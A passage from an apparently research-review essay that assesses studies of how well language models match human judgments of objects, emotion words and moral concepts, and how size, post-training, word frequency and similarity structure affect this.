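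Models also matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food. Animals are closer to natural kinds than furniture is, so this is slight evidence against the idea that natural kinds are the easiest concepts to learn. But the difference may partly reflect how many objects each category contained, because a rotation can fit a few points more easily than many.

### Size and instruction tuning

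Studdiford and colleagues were mainly interested in which properties of a model predict a good match. They repeated the whole procedure with 213 emotion words, such as "dread", "love" and "rage", and got similar results:

| Property of the model | Measure | Objects | Emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation lists | Correlation | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Width of the layers' internal networks | Correlation | 0.40 | 0.42 |
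| Longest text the model can take in | Correlation | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Instruction tuning | Regression coefficient | 0.135 | 0.235 |
| Number of attention heads | Regression coefficient | −0.048 | −0.178 |

Each regression coefficient measures one property's contribution with the others held fixed. For objects, the number of weights and the amount of training text also correlated with the match (0.45 and 0.33), but neither improved the prediction once the regression included the other properties.

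Emotion words mostly name states of mind, so they are no closer to evaluative concepts than happiness is. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that the two sets of words need different kinds of model. The causes are harder to identify, because developers tend to make newer models wider, train them on more text and improve their post-training at the same time. Capability alone is not enough, since GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models with much lower scores on standard tests.

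Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor for objects, but the way the researchers questioned base models may explain much of its effect. A base model received a single question followed by the word "Answer:", with no examples to show that a one-word answer should follow. Some of the resulting scores are hard to believe as measures of what the models know:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
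|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.127 | 0.431 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.369 | 0.433 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.294 | 0.446 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |

The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored no better than the 4B version and far worse than its predecessor. Qwen 2.5 7B also scored much worse than the older Qwen 2 7B. Random answers may also score near 0.1, since rotating one arrangement to fit another always produces some match. These base models had probably learned about the objects but did not treat the prompt as a question.

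Results from two OLMo models, each tested after successive stages of post-training, fit this explanation. Both models gained the most from the stage in which a model imitates example answers, which is also when it learns to answer questions reliably. The 7B version rose from 0.179 to 0.347 at that stage, then fell to 0.241 after the last stage, which rewards correct answers to problems that a computer can check.

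### Before and after post-training

Another test gave the opposite result. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. The model reads the instructions and the participant's answers so far, then predicts the next one. Its score is the usual training loss, counted only over people's responses, so lower is better. This test suits base models better because the transcript itself shows them what form the answers take.

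Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning. But the gap for instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in the Qwen 2 models to 0.16 in Qwen 3.5, even though the base models kept improving. The post-trained models' most probable answers were also right less often. Overconfidence alone would not explain this, because it would not change which answer is most probable.

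The collection includes moral judgments, such as those on dilemmas about self-driving cars and about failing to act. The gap appeared in every type of experiment but was largest for reasoning and language tasks. Studies of post-trained models may therefore somewhat underestimate how well models learn to predict people's moral judgments from predictive training alone.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found that whether post-training helps or hurts a model's predictions of human decisions depends on the task. The study compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and other multi-round games. After unreliable comparisons were excluded, the base model predicted people better in 213 cases and the post-trained model in 22. The base model was still better five times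 as often when both versions received the same plain prompt, so prompt format does not explain the result. But the post-trained model was better about four times as often on single-round games, and about twice as often on choices between lotteries.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training shifts a model's predictions towards what people approve of or what a theory recommends. This improves predictions when people behave as recommended, but makes them worse once players start to retaliate and return favours. Even in the longer games, the post-trained models did better in the first round, when players had no earlier moves to respond to.

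Games and lotteries are not evaluative concepts, but the same explanation may apply to consent. If it does, post-training should improve a model's match with ordinary people on threats, where they agree with the standard theory, and worsen it on Marvin's surgery, where most of them don't. Comparing the model before and after post-training would also help show whether a chatbot that denies that Marvin consented learned this from predicting text or from its developer's post-training.

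Base models separate kinds of moral concern before any post-training. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a direction for each of five foundations from about 200 short scenarios, then used it to score Reddit posts that people had labelled. Across seven base models, the scores of posts about a foundation would have to move by an average of 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations to match those of a baseline group. The separation is reliable but often slight, even at the layer where it was clearest for each foundation.

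Post-training changed this separation differently in different models. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B, but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen 2.5 7B, by between 0.09 and 0.34. A result from one developer's chatbot may therefore not hold for another's.

Evidence about scale has the same problem. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models depart further from the moral judgments of a representative sample of American adults. Most of them give too much weight to the foundations that liberals emphasize and too little to those that conservatives emphasize. Size may explain the larger departures, but so may the post-training that came with it.

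### What the training text contains

There is only weak evidence that a model learns "gold" better than "cruelty" because it has read "gold" more often. When Iaia and colleagues removed word frequency from the embeddings, only one model's match with people changed significantly. This tests whether that match depends on frequency, not whether a model learns common words better.

Studdiford and colleagues came closer to testing frequency by including three measures of it among nine attributes that might predict how well a model places an object. They report effects of concreteness, typicality and number of meanings, but not of frequency. However, overlapping measures can hide one another's effects when they are in the same regression. Common words also tend to have more meanings, so frequency could help a model in one way and hurt it in another.

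Stating a judgment outright in text may not help models learn it better. Writers often leave judgments unstated. Novelists seldom write "the betrayal was wrong", and hardly anyone writes that a surgeon did not harm her patient. But in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment with further training, plain statements such as "Stealing is wrong" gave the moral probe no advantage in accuracy, and they seemed to make the distinction easier to destroy with random noise. The probe failed at an average noise level of 5.63 across layers after the plain statements, compared with 6.94 and 7.38 after the two kinds of ordinary prose.

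That difference is smaller than it looks. Reblitz-Richardson tried only five noise levels, the highest of which were 3 and 10. The three averages are exactly what results if 10, 7 and 6 of the 16 layers failed at level 3 and the rest scored 10. The whole effect therefore comes from three or four layers in one small, partly trained model. The experiment does not support the idea that outright statements help, but it is only weak evidence that they do damage.

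A model can learn some things about morality from relatively little text. In the same small OLMo model, the average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.29 after 36,000 steps, and Reblitz-Richardson found about 0.26 in the finished model. By step 36,000, the model had trained on about 76 billion tokens, or 3.5 percent of the final 2.2 trillion. The remaining text hardly changed how closely the moral topics relate on average. Moral boundaries may take much longer to learn, since distinctions that depend on context, such as the one between lying to protect and lying to humiliate, became readable later than charged words did.

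*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tried to trace the moral answers of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model to their sources by matching phrases in the answers with the model's training data. Most of the matches were in the text used for prediction training. This is only slight evidence that the model learned its moral judgments through prediction, because that text makes up nearly all of the data and would supply most matches even for phrases unrelated to morality. A phrase can also match without having influenced the answer.

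Models may also struggle when familiar facts occur in a rare combination. The reworded scenarios are consistent with this, since elders, beards and shaving are all familiar, but few texts discuss whether it is wrong to shave an elder. But nobody has counted how often the original and reworded combinations occur in the training data, so rarity is only one of several possible explanations. For an open model such as OLMo, researchers could get the counts from the search index used to trace moral answers. A fair test would include equally rare combinations of physical facts, because small models also overlooked the moonlight on the night of a new moon.

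### Human-like similarities

If a model judges which acts are alike as people do, it should be able to learn people's values from fewer examples. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this by giving language models' similarity judgments to a simple learning program. One such program predicts the rating of a new act as

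$$\hat y = k^{\top}K^{-1}y$$

where $y$ lists the ratings it has already seen, $K$ contains the similarities among the rated acts, and $k$ contains the similarities between those acts and the new one. Suppose it has learned that stabbing and scalding both rate −3, and that their similarity to each other is 0.5. If the new act has the same similarity $s$ to both, the formula reduces to

$$\hat y = \frac{s\,(-3-3)}{1+0.5} = -4s$$

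If a model gives surgery a similarity of 0.6 to both acts, the program predicts −2.4, a severe condemnation. If another model gives it a similarity of 0.1, the program predicts −0.4, close to neutral. The program applies the same rule in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the models' similarity scores.

Wynn and colleagues used 50 short descriptions of acts and 20 language models, most of them small models that turn sentences into lists of numbers. People rated the acts from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities. The program practised on 25 acts for 1,000 steps, choosing one of ten at each step and receiving a score based on people's ratings. It then had to choose among the other 25 acts without further feedback. These are the correlations between how human-like a model's similarities were and the average score the program earned with them:

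| Quality | While learning | On new acts |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 |

Human-like similarities helped programs learn every quality except difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suspect that people disagree so much about what is difficult that their average rating doesn't reflect a shared view. If so, agreement among people predicts how well a program can learn a quality from their ratings, but Wynn and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

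The correlations are less certain than the paper's very small p-values suggest. With only 20 models, a correlation of 0.23 could easily be chance, and the smaller correlations could look significant only if the analysis counted repeated runs with the same model as separate results. The evidence that human-like similarities make learning safer is also mixed. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, the program chose slightly more acts rated below 50 while it was learning, though Wynn and colleagues report that these were mostly mild cases rated just under 50.

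Better models might have other advantages besides more human-like similarities, and these might explain the program's results. Two further experiments make this explanation less likely. When Wynn and colleagues gradually shifted each model's similarities towards people's, the program's results improved for every model. When they replaced the similarities with ones based only on the length of each description, the program chose a bad act 594 times in 1,000 steps, compared with 38 times using people's own similarities.

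The advantage of human-like similarities does not seem specific to values, since they helped more with popularity, which is mostly descriptive, than with fairness. The experiment included no categories such as fruit or tools, but the same formula would presumably work just as well for them. It also tested what a separate program could learn from a model's similarities rather than what the model itself had learned. When nine chatbots chose the acts directly, they made so few bad choices that the correlation with their scores was only 0.1.

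### Does being evaluative add anything?

The evidence on each predictor is uneven, and hardly any of it concerns borderline cases:

| Possible predictor of better learning | Internal states | Ratings, similarity and choices | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | Untested | Supported | Untested |
| Agreement among people | Untested | Untested, beyond its effect on the highest possible score | Untested |
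| Little dependence on context | Supported | Untested | Supported for moral cases, without a physical comparison |
| Larger model | Contradicted for harmful requests | Supported for objects and emotion words | Supported by some results, contradicted by others |
| Post-training | Contradicted as a general rule | Supported for similarity, contradicted for predicting people's choices | Untested on matched base models |
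| Frequent words | Untested | Contradicted, weakly | Untested |
| Judgments stated outright | Contradicted, weakly | Untested | Untested |
| Familiar combinations of facts | Untested | Untested | Untested, though the reworded scenarios fit |
| Human-like similarities | Untested | Supported for learning from ratings | Untested |
| Not being evaluative | Contradicted by one close comparison | Untested | Untested |

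To find out whether being evaluative matters in its own right, one could extend the regression that Studdiford and colleagues used for objects:

$$s_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1 a_i+\beta_2 c_i+\beta_3 d_i+\beta_4 v_i+u_j+\epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is how well model $j$ matches people on concept $i$, as a share of the highest possible score. $a_i$ is how much people agree about the concept, $c_i$ is how concrete it is, and $d_i$ is how much it depends on context. $v_i$ is 1 for an evaluative concept and 0 otherwise, $u_j$ is the model's general ability, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is noise. If $\beta_4$ is clearly negative, models learn evaluative concepts less well than agreement, concreteness and context dependence would predict. No known study has estimated $\beta_4$.

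The closest comparison, between Reblitz-Richardson's contextual moral pairs and grammatical pairs, showed almost no difference, which suggests that $\beta_4$ may be near zero, at least for probes. But it included no physical category, and distinguishing a protective lie from a humiliating one is much easier than judging a borderline case.

New controls by Liga and colleagues reveal another property that could be mistaken for evaluation, which is whether a sentence is about people or things. In the original comparison, the attention heads that carry moral verdicts contributed about a fifth more to judgments of conduct than to descriptions of things. The new controls were 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is at issue. When the prompt didn't include the word "morally", the heads contributed as much to these as to judgments of conduct, so at least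 half of the original difference was between people and things. This finding concerns which parts of a model are involved, not how well they perform, and a sentence in which something bad happens to someone is close to a description of harm. Still, a study that compares "cruel" with "cup" is also comparing a word about people with a word about things.

Estimating $\beta_4$ would require words that are exceptions to the usual associations, such as "slum," which is concrete but evaluative, and "ratio," which is abstract but purely descriptive. If nearly all the evaluative words in a sample are also abstract and disputed, a regression can't separate the effects of these properties.

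Models might learn evaluative concepts less well than physical ones even if $\beta_4$ were zero. Harm depends on context partly because judging it means weighing injury against benefit, so adjusting for context may remove part of what makes the concept evaluative. The adjustment could then account for the entire gap between harm and gold, even though models still do worse on harm. Anyone deciding whether to trust a model's verdicts about harm therefore needs the unadjusted gap. The adjusted figure is useful for deciding whether to reduce that gap by working on context, on disagreement among people or on evaluation itself.
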